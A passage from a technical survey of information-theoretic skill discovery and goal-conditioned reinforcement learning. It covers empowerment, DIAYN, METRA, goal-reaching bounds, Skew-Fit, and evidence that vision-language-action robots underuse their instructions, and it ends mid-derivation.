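The idea grew out of empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in *Empowerment* (2005) so that researchers would not have to design and adjust a utility function for every new case. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that, without noise, this is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent's actions can produce. If an agent on a grid can stay put or move one square in any of four directions, it can reach five squares in one step from the middle of a room but only three from a corner. Its empowerment is therefore 2.32 bits in the middle and 1.58 bits in the corner, so an agent that maximises empowerment moves out of corners.

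*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) used neural networks to estimate empowerment in larger environments. Like earlier work, it measured the information between a fixed sequence of actions and the resulting state. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) argued that this measure can greatly underestimate an agent's control, because an agent that commits to a sequence in advance cannot react to what happens on the way.

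One experiment used a grid world to compare following a fixed sequence of moves with checking position before each move. A narrow corridor opens into a square room with a chessboard floor. On one colour only left and right are safe moves, and on the other only up and down. A wrong move drops the agent into a trap that it rarely escapes. Moves sometimes fail, so an agent following a fixed sequence soon loses track of which colour it is on. Empowerment calculated from fixed sequences is low in the room and falls as the sequences get longer. An agent that checks its position before each move can cross the room safely, and the one trained in the experiment learned to reach many different parts of it.

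Their method, VIC, therefore gives each label a policy that responds to the current state. It maximises outcome information, I(O;Z), through the variational lower bound from the previous section. A network predicts the label from the final state, and the agent's reward is higher when the network assigns the true label a higher probability. In an ordinary grid world with random pushes and 30 equally likely labels, the agent learned to go to a different small area for each label. The maximum possible I(O;Z) was log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits.

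VIC can also learn how often to draw each label. Suppose label 1 always leads to one state, while labels 2 and 3 both lead to another. Drawing the three equally often gives 0.92 bits of mutual information. Drawing label 1 half the time gives 1 bit, because the agent then uses its two distinct skills equally often.

### How DIAYN works

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced DIAYN, which later researchers commonly use as a baseline. Its training loop has five steps:

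1. Draw a label z, with every label equally likely, and keep it for the whole episode.
2. Run the policy π(a | s, z), which receives the label along with the current state.
3. Train a classifier, called the discriminator, to guess the label from each state the agent visits. Its guess is q(z|s).
4. Reward the policy at each step with log q(z|s) − log p(z), and add a bonus for acting randomly.
5. Repeat with a new label.

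With four labels, p(z) is 1/4, and the reward in bits is 2 + log₂ q(z|s). The reward is 2 bits in a state where the discriminator gives the right label a probability of 100%, zero where that probability is 25% (chance), and −4.6 bits where it is 1%. The average reward is a lower bound on the state information, I(S;Z).

At first the labels have no effect on behaviour, so training depends on small accidental differences. For example, the agent may happen to go left slightly more often under label 3. The discriminator learns to predict label 3 when the agent is on the left. The policy is then rewarded for going left under that label, so it does so more often. The policy and the discriminator improve together instead of competing, which Eysenbach and colleagues say avoids many of the instabilities of adversarial training.

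The term −log p(z) is the same in every state, but it matters when the agent can end an episode early. Without it, every reward would be zero or negative, and the agent would do best to stop as soon as possible.

Before simplification, the full objective is

I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S)

DIAYN therefore rewards state information and penalises action information. Eysenbach and colleagues want skills that an outside observer could distinguish, and an observer cannot tell how hard a robot grips a cup if the cup doesn't move. Actions that differ between labels therefore earn nothing unless they lead to different states. The penalty can't remove all action information, because the skills can only lead to different states if their actions differ somewhere. The objective simplifies to

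H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

The first two terms are the state information again, and the last is the randomness of each skill's actions, which the bonus in step 4 encourages.

DIAYN's discriminator is applied to every state in an episode, whereas VIC's is applied only to the final one, so DIAYN's policy gets feedback throughout. DIAYN also keeps the label probabilities fixed, so every skill keeps getting practice. When Eysenbach and colleagues trained VIC on a simulated running robot and let it learn those probabilities, it soon drew only a handful of labels. Skills that were already distinct came up more often, so only they got enough practice to improve.

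DADS, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2019, reverses the guess. Its network predicts the next state from the current state and the label, and the agent earns more when the prediction is good under its own label but poor under the others. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, explain the difference between the two approaches through the symmetry of mutual information:

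I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

DIAYN uses the first form, and DADS uses a version of the second. The second form contains H(S), the variety of states the agent visits, and explicitly maximising H(S) helps to diversify skills in practice. The two forms are equal, though, so neither has a higher maximum. DADS has the advantage that a planner can use its predictions to choose a sequence of skills for a later task.

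### What DIAYN learned

In an empty box where the agent could move in any direction, six skills spread out from the centre and away from each other. On two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum and driving a weak car up a hill, some skills solved the task in several distinct ways, although training never used the task's reward.

Eysenbach and colleagues then trained three simulated robots. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. Falling over earns as much reward as running, as long as the discriminator can recognise it. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The ant, a four-legged robot, learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, though never in a straight line.

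Someone still has to try the skills and compare their task rewards to find out which one solves a task. Eysenbach and colleagues took the best skill for each robot and trained it further on the usual benchmark task. It learned faster than a policy trained from scratch, but their comparison leaves out the training used to discover the skills.

They also trained a second policy to choose among the finished skills every 10 or 100 steps. It got the half-cheetah over hurdles and the ant through a series of waypoints, and outperformed three standard methods that started without skills. The ant did better still when they used their own knowledge of which differences would matter and showed the discriminator only the ant's centre of mass during skill discovery, so that skills had to differ in where the ant went.

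In their analysis of a simple grid, maximising mutual information keeps the skills apart, but they spread out because of the bonus for randomness. With two labels and no bonus, skills that wander evenly over opposite halves of the grid score the maximum of 1 bit, but so do two skills that press against a wall on neighbouring squares forever. The bonus rules out the second solution in practice, because a skill that acts randomly needs a large area to wander in without straying into the other skill's territory. It also favours areas with short borders.

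### Why small differences are enough

In a more complicated body, random actions may only produce twitching. Suppose a robot raises its arm by a centimetre under one label and lowers it by a centimetre under the other. A discriminator with access to the joint angles will distinguish these skills every time, so the agent receives the full 1 bit. Walking ten metres north or ten metres south would also yield 1 bit, but is much harder to learn.

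DIAYN's skills often differ only in minor ways. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the KL divergence in the definition of mutual information. The divergence reaches its maximum once two skills never visit the same states, so moving them further apart adds nothing. Minor numerical differences are enough to distinguish the skills, because neural networks detect them easily. Park and colleagues give a related explanation for these skills, which they call static. Stretching or shrinking the space of states only relabels the states one-to-one, which leaves mutual information unchanged, so mutual information doesn't depend on how far the agent travels.

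Durugkar, Hansen and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control*, using a building with four rooms. The agent started in the centre of one room, with four labels and 40 steps per skill, enough to reach the diagonally opposite room. Under VIC, the skills went only to the four corners of the starting room. When the researchers instead rewarded distance from the starting point, with a penalty for heading the same way as another skill, the agent travelled deep into both neighbouring rooms.

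Park and colleagues found that a robot arm trained with DIAYN learned to move its gripper around and ignored the object it could push across the table. This happened because moving the gripper is easier than pushing the object and already makes the labels distinguishable.

Skills can also be easy to recognise without giving the agent control over anything in particular. In *Focused Skill Discovery*, Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025) describe a robot with one skill that picks up a wrench and another that picks up a hammer. The robot can collect both tools by using one skill after the other if neither skill disturbs anything else. The researchers trained a separate discriminator for each feature of the environment and penalised each skill for changing features it wasn't meant to affect. With the same number of skill executions, the agent could reach three times as many states as with ordinary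 skills.

An earlier method, DUSDi, was meant to limit side effects by minimising the mutual information between the label and the other features. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that this does not penalise the side effects themselves. For example, if a robot knocks over the same vase under every label, the vase carries no information about the label, so the penalty is zero.

### Rewarding distance

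The Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. If two skills each always end at a different point, moving those points ten times further apart makes the Wasserstein distance between their end-point distributions ten times larger but leaves the KL divergence unchanged. Several groups therefore replaced mutual information with the Wasserstein dependency measure, which uses the Wasserstein distance where mutual information uses the KL divergence.

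The result depends on how one defines the distance between states. An earlier method called LSD used ordinary distance in the space of sensor readings, and the robot arm trained with it also moved its gripper and left the object alone. Park and colleagues instead counted a change as large if it was rare under the agent's current skills. Moving the gripper soon became common and stopped earning reward, so the robot learned to push the object in different directions.

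METRA, which Park, Rybkin and Levine introduced in 2023, measures distance in time steps. It trains a network φ that turns each state into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point on a map. Each skill is a direction z on that map, and the reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the distance the agent has moved across the map in direction z. METRA requires that states one step apart lie no more than 1 unit apart on the map. Otherwise the network could raise the reward by enlarging the map, without the agent travelling any farther. With this limit, the agent can only score highly by reaching states many steps away.

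### The case that METRA still maximises mutual information

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that most of METRA's success can be explained without Wasserstein distances, although METRA's results had seemed to show that mutual information was the wrong thing to maximise.

Zheng and colleagues note that METRA's theory limits the distance on its map between every pair of neighbouring states, but its training procedure limits only the average squared distance. After long training on the ant, that average was 0.988, while the distances for individual pairs varied widely. They also show that the objective METRA actually uses to learn its map approximates a contrastive lower bound on mutual information that is closely related to InfoNCE. When they replaced METRA's objective for the map with this bound, the ant explored as much ground as before.

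The policy's reward is where METRA departs from mutual information. The contrastive bound would give the policy

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z − ln E[exp((φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z′)]

where the average is over random labels z′. METRA keeps only the first part. Zheng and colleagues call the second part an anti-exploration term, and interpret METRA's policy as maximising mutual information plus a bonus for exploration that comes from leaving this term out.

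Removing the second term turns a reward for being recognisable into a reward for distance. Take a one-dimensional map with two labels, +1 and −1, where the agent moves in the correct direction for its label. If it moves 1 unit across the map in a step, the full expression gives 0.82 bits. If it moves 3 units, the expression gives 0.996 bits, and no step can earn more than 1 bit because the label carries only 1 bit of information. Without the second term, tripling the distance triples the reward.

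Zheng and colleagues built a simpler method on this analysis, contrastive successor features (CSF). It learns the map by maximising the contrastive bound and gives the policy the same reward as METRA. They compared it with METRA and four older methods, including DIAYN and DADS, on six simulated control tasks, with ten training runs for each result. CSF performed about as well as METRA overall, and each did better on some tasks. On the humanoid, both explored more than the older methods. When the agent had to pick a skill to reach a given goal without further training, METRA did slightly better than CSF on the humanoid, while all six methods did about equally well on the half-cheetah.

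They also put the anti-exploration term back into CSF's reward, so that the policy maximised only the mutual information bound. CSF then failed to discover skills on the ant. Its performance also collapsed when they replaced the product of map movement and label with other formulas that could serve equally well as critics for estimating mutual information.

These experiments show that a Wasserstein objective isn't needed to learn a good map. But they also support the original complaint, since the policy that failed was the one that maximised only mutual information. Zheng and colleagues defend mutual information with a correction that rewards the agent for covering ground.

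### Skills cannot cover every task

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that even skills which fully maximise mutual information do not, in general, include the best policy for every reward.

A policy can be described by the share of time it spends in each state. The shares that policies can achieve form a solid shape with flat sides and corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, some policy at a corner is optimal. Mutual information is the average KL divergence of the skills' shares from their overall average, so maximising it also places the skills at corners. However, it selects only corners that are as far as possible from that average, and it never needs more distinct skills than there are states, although the shape can have many more corners.

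Suppose a slippery building has three rooms. An agent can stay mostly in any one of them, spending 80% of its time there and 10% in each of the others. It can also patrol between rooms 1 and 2, spending 47% of its time in each and 6% in room 3. If every other policy is a mixture of these four, the maximum mutual information is about 0.66 bits, reached by using the three staying policies equally often. Each of those is 0.66 bits from their average, while the patrol is only 0.32 bits from it, so the patrol doesn't become a skill. If room 3 later turns out to be dangerous, the patrol is the best policy, and no single skill does as well.

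More encouragingly, the same paper shows that the average over the skills is the best distribution to start further training from, under two assumptions. An adversary picks the reward after the skills are fixed, and the difficulty of adapting is measured by the KL divergence between the new policy's distribution of states and the starting one. In the example, the average spends a third of the time in each room, which is at most 0.66 bits from any policy the agent might need. The guarantee depends on that measure of difficulty, and the number of training steps a real algorithm needs may be quite different.

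### Where useful behaviour comes from

The number of possible movements grows exponentially with the number of joints, and most of them are useless. Recent methods therefore add a second source of guidance towards useful behaviour. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* uses a language model to describe each state, and the agent gets more reward for reaching states with different descriptions. A user's prompt determines what the descriptions mention. If they mention only how far an object has moved, the agent gets no reward for moving its arm without moving the object.

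*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of human movement. Its simulated humanoid has 69 controllable degrees of freedom, while the robots on which DIAYN had learned basic locomotion have three to six. On this humanoid, DIAYN did not produce meaningful behaviour, and METRA's skills moved the arms, legs and head independently and arbitrarily.

The method starts with 20 recorded motions, such as walking, running, sidestepping and punching. Before the humanoid moves, a network learns to assign each recording its own direction on a sphere, and these directions become labels. DIAYN's reward for being distinguishable then becomes a reward for imitation. The discriminator already associates the direction for "walking" with the poses in the walking recording, so the agent makes its label recognisable by adopting those poses.

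Labels that lie between or near the recorded directions produce variations on the recorded movements. The recordings contained one sidestep, to the right, and the humanoid learned to sidestep while turning by different amounts. It also learned to punch at targets in new positions. For running, Rho and colleagues scored how closely the generated movements matched the recordings, with lower scores being better. Their method scored 9.4, DIAYN 132 and METRA 140. DIAYN and METRA were trained without the recordings, so the gap shows how much the recordings contribute and doesn't show that one objective is better than another.

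They also tried to build the method on METRA, but found that its reward fails for repetitive movement. After a full cycle of steps, a walking humanoid returns to its starting pose. If the state describes only the body, the start and end are the same point on METRA's map, so the total reward is zero. Adding the humanoid's position or the time to the state did not help, because the policy then focused on those numbers. Mutual information avoids this problem because a repeated pose can still identify the label. It does not depend on distance, which is an advantage once the recordings have supplied the behaviour.

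*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the recordings with competition. Its agents play one-on-one games against earlier versions of themselves. Two ants try to push each other out of an arena or to score a touch with a front leg, two robot arms play air hockey, and two humanoids box. A high-level policy observes the whole game and picks one of five or six labels every ten steps. A low-level policy, which observes only the agent's own body, turns the label into movement. Both policies receive the game's reward, and the low-level policy also receives a small DIAYN-style reward for making its label recognisable.

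They argue that mutual information determines which label a behaviour should have, while something else has to determine which behaviours are worth having. In their view, that is undirected exploration in DIAYN, the recordings in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, and the need to win in their own method. The boxing humanoid learned separate skills for walking, punching and guarding, although the game's rules don't define any of them as a skill.

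Rho and colleagues compared methods by having a vision-language model describe a short video of each skill in a sentence, then measuring how much the sentences differed. The skills learned by their method scored about twice as high as the best of DIAYN, DADS and METRA on the ant and the humanoid, and 28% higher on the robot arm. If the model identified no meaningful behaviour in a skill, every pair containing that skill counted as identical, so the score measures both how varied the behaviour is and whether a model can recognise it.

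In a more practical test, five people, including two of the paper's authors, replaced the high-level policy and chose skills using a keyboard, with one key for each skill. They steered the ant and the humanoid through mazes and made the ant push a cube. The robots had not been trained on these tasks. After at most five minutes of practice, the players succeeded in at least 84% of attempts on each task.

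Some of the skills are static when used alone. In air hockey, each one moves the robot's hand to a particular part of the table and holds it there, and switching between them produces the fast strokes that hit the puck. The boxing humanoid punches much harder if it leans back before switching to another skill. The effect of a label can therefore depend on the agent's state when it receives the label, and Rho and colleagues warn that too many such dependencies would make the controls hard to understand. The game also limits what the agent can learn. Rho and colleagues do not expect a humanoid trained only to box to learn delicate work with its hands, because nothing in boxing requires it.

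## How is learning to reach goals related to maximising mutual information?

In skill discovery, a label means whatever the agent learns to do when given it. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning starts from goals that already have a meaning, such as positions on a map, and rewards the agent more the closer it gets to them. Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021) showed in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* that both approaches maximise the same variational lower bound on mutual information, but use different models to predict the goal from the behaviour.

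### From a Gaussian guess to a distance reward

With S for the state the agent reaches, the bound in nats is

I(S;G) ≥ H(G) + E[ln q(g|s)]

A skill-discovery method trains the guessing model q, the discriminator, alongside the policy. Suppose the designer fixes q in advance instead. Goals and states are points in the same space, with d coordinates, and the model assumes that the goal was probably somewhere near the state the agent reached. A Gaussian centred on that state, with standard deviation σ in every direction, expresses this:

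q(g|s) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) exp( −‖g − s‖² / 2σ² )

Here ‖g − s‖ is the distance between the goal and the state. Taking the logarithm gives

ln q(g|s) = −‖g − s‖² / 2σ² − (d/2) ln(2πσ²)

and substituting this into the bound gives

I(S;G) ≥ −E‖g − s‖² / 2σ² + H(G) − (d/2) ln(2πσ²)

The designer chooses σ and the goal distribution, so the agent can change only the first term. Maximising the bound therefore means minimising the average squared distance to the goal, which is a standard objective for goal-reaching agents.

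Choi and colleagues note that this bound is generally very loose, since the model never adapts to the agent. The fixed model also keeps the reward the same throughout training, which makes learning more stable. *Hierarchical Empowerment* describes how a fixed Gaussian also helps early in training, when an agent tends to end up near its starting point under every label. A learned discriminator can't distinguish the labels at that stage, so it gives the policy little training signal, and the unchanged policy produces no new behaviour for the discriminator to learn from. The fixed Gaussian rewards a step towards the goal even when the behaviours overlap.

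### Swapped destinations

The fixed model also ties each goal to one particular outcome. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, and its goal is equally likely to be the point one metre to the left or one metre to the right. The table compares four agents. The middle column gives the bound for a fully trained discriminator that can read positions to the centimetre. The last column gives the average of −‖g − s‖²/2σ², with σ set to one metre. The best possible score in that column is zero.

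| Agent | Learned discriminator (bits) | Fixed Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to its goal | 1 | 0 |
| Moves one centimetre towards its goal | 1 | −0.49 |
| Always goes to the left point | 0 | −1 |
| Goes to the opposite point | 1 | −2 |

The agent that swaps the destinations gets the maximum score with the learned discriminator, because ending up on the right always means the goal was on the left. So does any other agent whose goal can be reliably inferred from where it ends up. With the fixed Gaussian, the agent that swaps the destinations scores lowest, below one that ignores its goal.

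Both models still give valid lower bounds. If we convert the Gaussian into probabilities for the two possible goals, the bound is 0.82 bits for the agent that goes to its goal and −2.07 bits for the agent that swaps the two goals. The true mutual information is 1 bit in both cases. The bound is useful as a reward because it is much looser for the second agent.

The example of the agent that moves one centimetre shows that the Gaussian also makes distance matter, although mutual information ignores it. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result, that in continuous environments a state can offer unlimited empowerment while giving the agent arbitrarily little help in adapting to a new reward.

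Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, analyse what happens when a machine that assists people swaps the outcomes of their goals. In their example, a person has one of two goals and achieves it 90% of the time. The other 10% of episodes end in the same failure whichever goal the person had, so the mutual information is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the interface so that each goal produces the other's outcome, the mutual information is still 0.9 bits, but the success rate falls to zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that such a swap matters when the labels are somebody else's goals, though it is harmless when an agent makes up its own.

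### What success guarantees

A high success rate does guarantee high mutual information. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, consider N equally likely goal states and an agent that is in the goal state at a set time with average probability J. They prove that

I(O;G) ≥ log₂ N − h(J) − (1 − J) log₂(N − 1)

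where O is the state at that time and h(J) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability J. With four rooms and a success rate of 70%, this gives 0.64 bits. That is exactly the score of the 70% agent from the first section, whose errors are spread evenly over the other rooms.

Inferring success from mutual information requires an extra condition, which Modirshanechi and colleagues call consistency. The agent must be at least as good at reaching each goal when given that goal as when given any other. An agent that swaps destinations does not meet this condition. They also prove an upper bound on the mutual information for a consistent agent. With four rooms and 70% success, the bound is 1.4 bits.

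The upper bound also implies that a consistent agent with 1 bit of outcome information must succeed at least half the time. An agent that enters room 1 for goals 1 and 2, and room 3 for goals 3 and 4, has 1 bit and succeeds exactly half the time. An inconsistent agent could have the full 2 bits and never succeed.

These results depend on what counts as reaching a goal. Modirshanechi and colleagues distinguish being at the goal at an exact time, reaching it at any time before a deadline, and spending as much time there as possible, with earlier visits counting for more. The best behaviour can differ between the three. If the goal is across a river, for example, the agent may have to choose between a quick jump that rarely succeeds and a slow but reliable bridge.

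The right mutual information to maximise depends on how reaching a goal is defined. Skills that take different routes to the same place can have the maximum information between label and route, yet be useless for reaching a chosen place at an exact time. Modirshanechi and colleagues link reaching a goal at an exact time to information about the state at that time, and rewarding time spent at the goal to information about the state at a random time. They found no existing skill-discovery objective that closely matches reaching a goal by a deadline.

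### Letting the model learn part of the reward

Choi and colleagues describe the fixed Gaussian and the fully learned discriminator as two ends of a spectrum, and tried several models in between. One keeps the Gaussian centred on the state but learns a separate standard deviation for each coordinate. For coordinate i, the part of the bound that depends on σᵢ is

−ln σᵢ − (average squared error in coordinate i) / 2σᵢ²

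This is highest when σᵢ equals the agent's typical (root-mean-square) error in that coordinate. The reward therefore penalises an error of a given size more heavily in coordinates the agent controls well than in the rest.

They tested this on a simulated point that moves in two dimensions, with strong random gusts along one of them. The learned standard deviations were 0.368 in the calm direction and 1.648 in the windy one. Since the Gaussian divides squared errors by σ², an error in the calm direction is penalised about 20 times as much as an equal error in the windy one. In a ten-dimensional version, the agent learned to reach goals in the calm dimension sooner than an agent with equal, fixed standard deviations.

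The swapped agent still scores badly because the Gaussian is still centred on the state. However, the agent's weaknesses now affect how much each part of the goal counts, which is a problem for someone who cares mostly about the windy direction.

If the model can also learn where to centre the Gaussian, an agent can score well without reaching its goal. Choi and colleagues tried centring it on As, where A is a learned matrix. They gave the agent scrambled coordinates, each a mixture of its true horizontal and vertical position. The matrix recovered the two underlying directions, but only up to rotation and reflection. In the corridor, the swap is a reflection, so with A = −1 the agent that goes to the opposite point gets the best possible score.

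Ruiz-Serra and colleagues analyse a model that guesses the agent's goal using only which goals an episode satisfied. It learns a single number, which sets how strongly it favours those goals. If the agent reliably avoids its goal, the best value is negative, and this one number is enough to keep the bound on mutual information above zero.

DISCERN, the method in *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, learns its reward from images but keeps much of the link between reaching goals and maximising mutual information. Each goal is an image the agent has seen before. At the end of an episode, a network converts the final image and the goal image into two lists of numbers. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists, with negative values set to zero. The network learns to pick out the true goal from among decoy images, much as in InfoNCE.

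Because the same network processes both images, a final image identical to the goal always earns the maximum reward of 1. If an agent swaps two destinations, its final image matches the other goal perfectly, so the network can do no better than chance at picking the true goal from the two.

The network can still learn to ignore parts of the image, which is useful when the agent can't control them. In the main experiment, the researchers tested DISCERN on two Atari games, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, and counted a goal as reached if the player's character finished close to its position in the goal image. DISCERN reached a large share of the goals, while agents trained with three other rewards, including one based on pixel differences, didn't reliably reach them in either game. In Seaquest, DISCERN matched the submarine's position and ignored the fish, which the player doesn't control.

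Like learned standard deviations, the reward can leave out things that are merely difficult to control. On a task with a pole hinged to a moving cart, DISCERN learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle.

*Learn Goal-Conditioned Policy with Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trains two policies. The first learns skills with DIAYN's objective, and the states it reaches, given as images or text, become goals for the second. The second policy earns reward when the discriminator can identify the first policy's skill label from the second policy's behaviour. Liu and colleagues train the discriminator only on the first policy's behaviour, so the second policy can't change which behaviour goes with each label and has to produce behaviour the discriminator already associates with that label.

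### Choosing which goals to practise

So far the goal distribution has been fixed, so H(G) was a constant. Skew-Fit, which Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2020), in *Skew-Fit*, introduced for robots that set their own goals, tries to increase it. They start from

I(S;G) = H(G) − H(G|S)

Practising varied goals makes H(G) large, and reliably reaching them brings H(G|S) to zero. Varied goals aren't enough on their own, because an agent could ignore them all and stay in one place.

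When goals are images, drawing them evenly is difficult because nobody has a list of all the images the robot could see. Skew-Fit builds up an even distribution from experience. The robot tries to reach some goals, and a generative model learns how common each resulting state is. The method then gives rare states more weight, trains a new model on the reweighted states, and draws the next goals from that model.

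For example, suppose a door is closed in 90% of the states and open in 10%. Weighting each state by one over its probability makes open and closed doors equally common among the next goals. A gentler weighting, one over the square root of the probability, makes 75% of the doors closed and 25% open. Pong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating this process leads to an even distribution over all reachable states.

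In the key Skew-Fit experiment, a real robot arm learned to open a door from camera images, without a person providing goals or rewards. With Skew-Fit, the robot opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half. With the same goal-reaching method but no Skew-Fit, it only began to open the door after five hours. In a simulated version, the goals generated without Skew-Fit always showed the door closed, so the agent rarely had a reason to practise opening it.

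Later work has kept both halves of this objective, often with different techniques. *Hierarchical Empowerment* still rewards achievement with the fixed Gaussian, but also learns how large the region of goals should be. The region grows when the agent can reach goals near its edge and shrinks when it can't.

Singh, Saket and Raghuveer (2025), in *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning*, describe several other descendants. Contrastive RL and quasimetric RL replace straight-line distance to the goal with a learned distance. MEGA and PEG choose goals that extend what the agent can reach. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an idea close to Skew-Fit's by having the agent practise the behaviours rarest in its recent experience.

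### Testing skills as if they were goals

Researchers often compared skill-discovery methods by the value of the bound each method reached. Choi and colleagues thought this was a poor comparison. The value can stop rising once the discriminator recognises every label, and it doesn't always reflect the quality of the behaviour. Its maximum also depends on the number of labels.

They proposed a test called latent goal reaching, which treats the learned labels as goals:

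1. Choose a target state.
2. Ask the discriminator which label best fits that state.
3. Run the policy with that label.
4. Measure the distance between the final state and the target.

The result is a distance between states, so it can be compared across methods that use different kinds of labels. But it can't detect swapped destinations. If the target is on the left, the discriminator supplies the label that sends the agent left, even if that label is "right". To test whether an agent follows a person's goals, the experimenter has to skip the second step and supply the person's own goal input.

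Choi and colleagues used the test to evaluate a form of hindsight relabelling for DIAYN, which trains the policy as if its label had been the one the discriminator predicts from the final state. They took target states from other agents they had trained to move at various velocities, and measured the squared error in velocity.

| Robot, with 1,000 labels | Bound without relabelling | Bound with relabelling | Velocity error without | Velocity error with |
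|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | −8.3 | −4.4 | 1.16 | 0.51 |
| Humanoid | −8.9 | 3.4 | 0.33 | 1.57 |

On the half-cheetah, the bound and the velocity error both improved. On the humanoid, the bound improved even more, and the discriminator's accuracy at recognising labels rose from 10% to 76%, but the labels became much less useful for moving at a chosen velocity, with the velocity error almost five times as large. The test covers only the targets the experimenter selects, so it would not measure whether a humanoid had learned hundreds of distinct poses.

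## Why do some trained agents barely use their goal input?

An agent that receives a goal throughout its training may still learn to ignore it. Action information, I(A;G|S), helps to explain why. It can measure how much actions depend on goals in either the training data or the trained policy. If the dependence in the data is weak, training an agent to imitate that data does little to make its own actions depend on the goal.

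Imitation learning trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the state and the goal. The lowest average loss it can reach is H(A|S,G). A policy that ignores the goal can get down to H(A|S). The difference is

H(A|S) − H(A|S,G) = I(A;G|S)

so the action information in the data is exactly what an imitator gains by using its goal input. Mutual information is symmetric, which puts a ceiling on this gain:

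I(A;G|S) = H(G|S) − H(G|S,A) ≤ H(G|S)

If the state already reveals the goal, H(G|S) is zero and the goal input adds nothing.

Suppose 98% of the images in a robot's training data show a single object, always with the instruction to pick it up. The other 2% show a cup and a sponge, and the instruction is equally likely to name either. H(G|S) is then 0.02 bits. A robot that ignores its instructions and picks an object at random has an average training loss only 0.02 bits higher than one that follows them. In a kitchen where both objects are always on the table, it would pick up the wrong one half the time.

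The bound doesn't force the robot to ignore its instructions. When the table holds only one object, the data are equally consistent with a robot that follows its instructions and one that ignores them. Whether the trained robot follows them depends on the network and the training method, so an experimenter has to test the robot to find out.

Much of the recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually take a model already trained on images and text and add a network that produces the movements. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, point out that a recording of one task contains many images and actions but only one instruction. They prove that if H(G|S) is at most ε, ignoring the instruction raises the best possible loss by at most ε. They also argue that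 training drifts towards the policy that ignores instructions because that policy is simpler, which is plausible but not covered by the proof.

To estimate H(G|S), they trained a classifier to guess the instruction from a single image. On part of LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the estimate was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ with ten instructions. On their own dataset, which has 75 instructions, it was 0.072. If they used natural logarithms, that is about 0.1 bits out of a possible 6.2. The images came from random points in each recording, so many of them may show the robot already holding the right object. H(G|S) could be much higher at the start of an episode, when the robot still has to choose.

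### When the scene gives away the instruction

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a standard vision-language-action model on images alone and compared its success rate with that of the same model trained on images and instructions. The comparison covered 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, and the four parts of LIBERO.

| Test | Images only | Images and instructions |
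|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In LIBERO Spatial, Object and Long, each scene is paired with one task, so the robot can work out what to do by looking. In LIBERO Goal, the same bowls, stove and drawer appear in several tasks, such as putting a bowl in the drawer or on the stove. The 9.8% success rate is about what one would expect if the robot picked one of the ten tasks at random.

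In Lian and colleagues' experiments, a model that never saw an instruction did well on four of the five tests, so those four can't show whether a model uses its instructions. This doesn't establish their broader conclusion that standard models often ignore language, because the ordinary model may still use the instructions it gets. On LIBERO Goal it clearly did, since it could hardly have reached 97.4% without them.

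They also trained both versions on recordings of real robots in varied surroundings. The images-only model reached a loss of 0.13, and the ordinary model, which also received instructions, reached 0.08. They call these losses comparable, although the second is almost 40% lower. On SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different from the recordings, the images-only model almost never succeeded, while the ordinary model succeeded 55.2% of the time. Training with instructions therefore made a large difference on this test, even though the images-only model had fitted the training data fairly well.

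### Rewarding dependence on the instruction

LangForce is a training method meant to make the model's actions depend more on the instruction. It starts from the log-ratio between the policy and the base policy, whose average is the action information. Bayes' rule gives a second form of the same ratio:

log [π(a|s,g) / p(a|s)] = log p(g|s,a) − log p(g|s)

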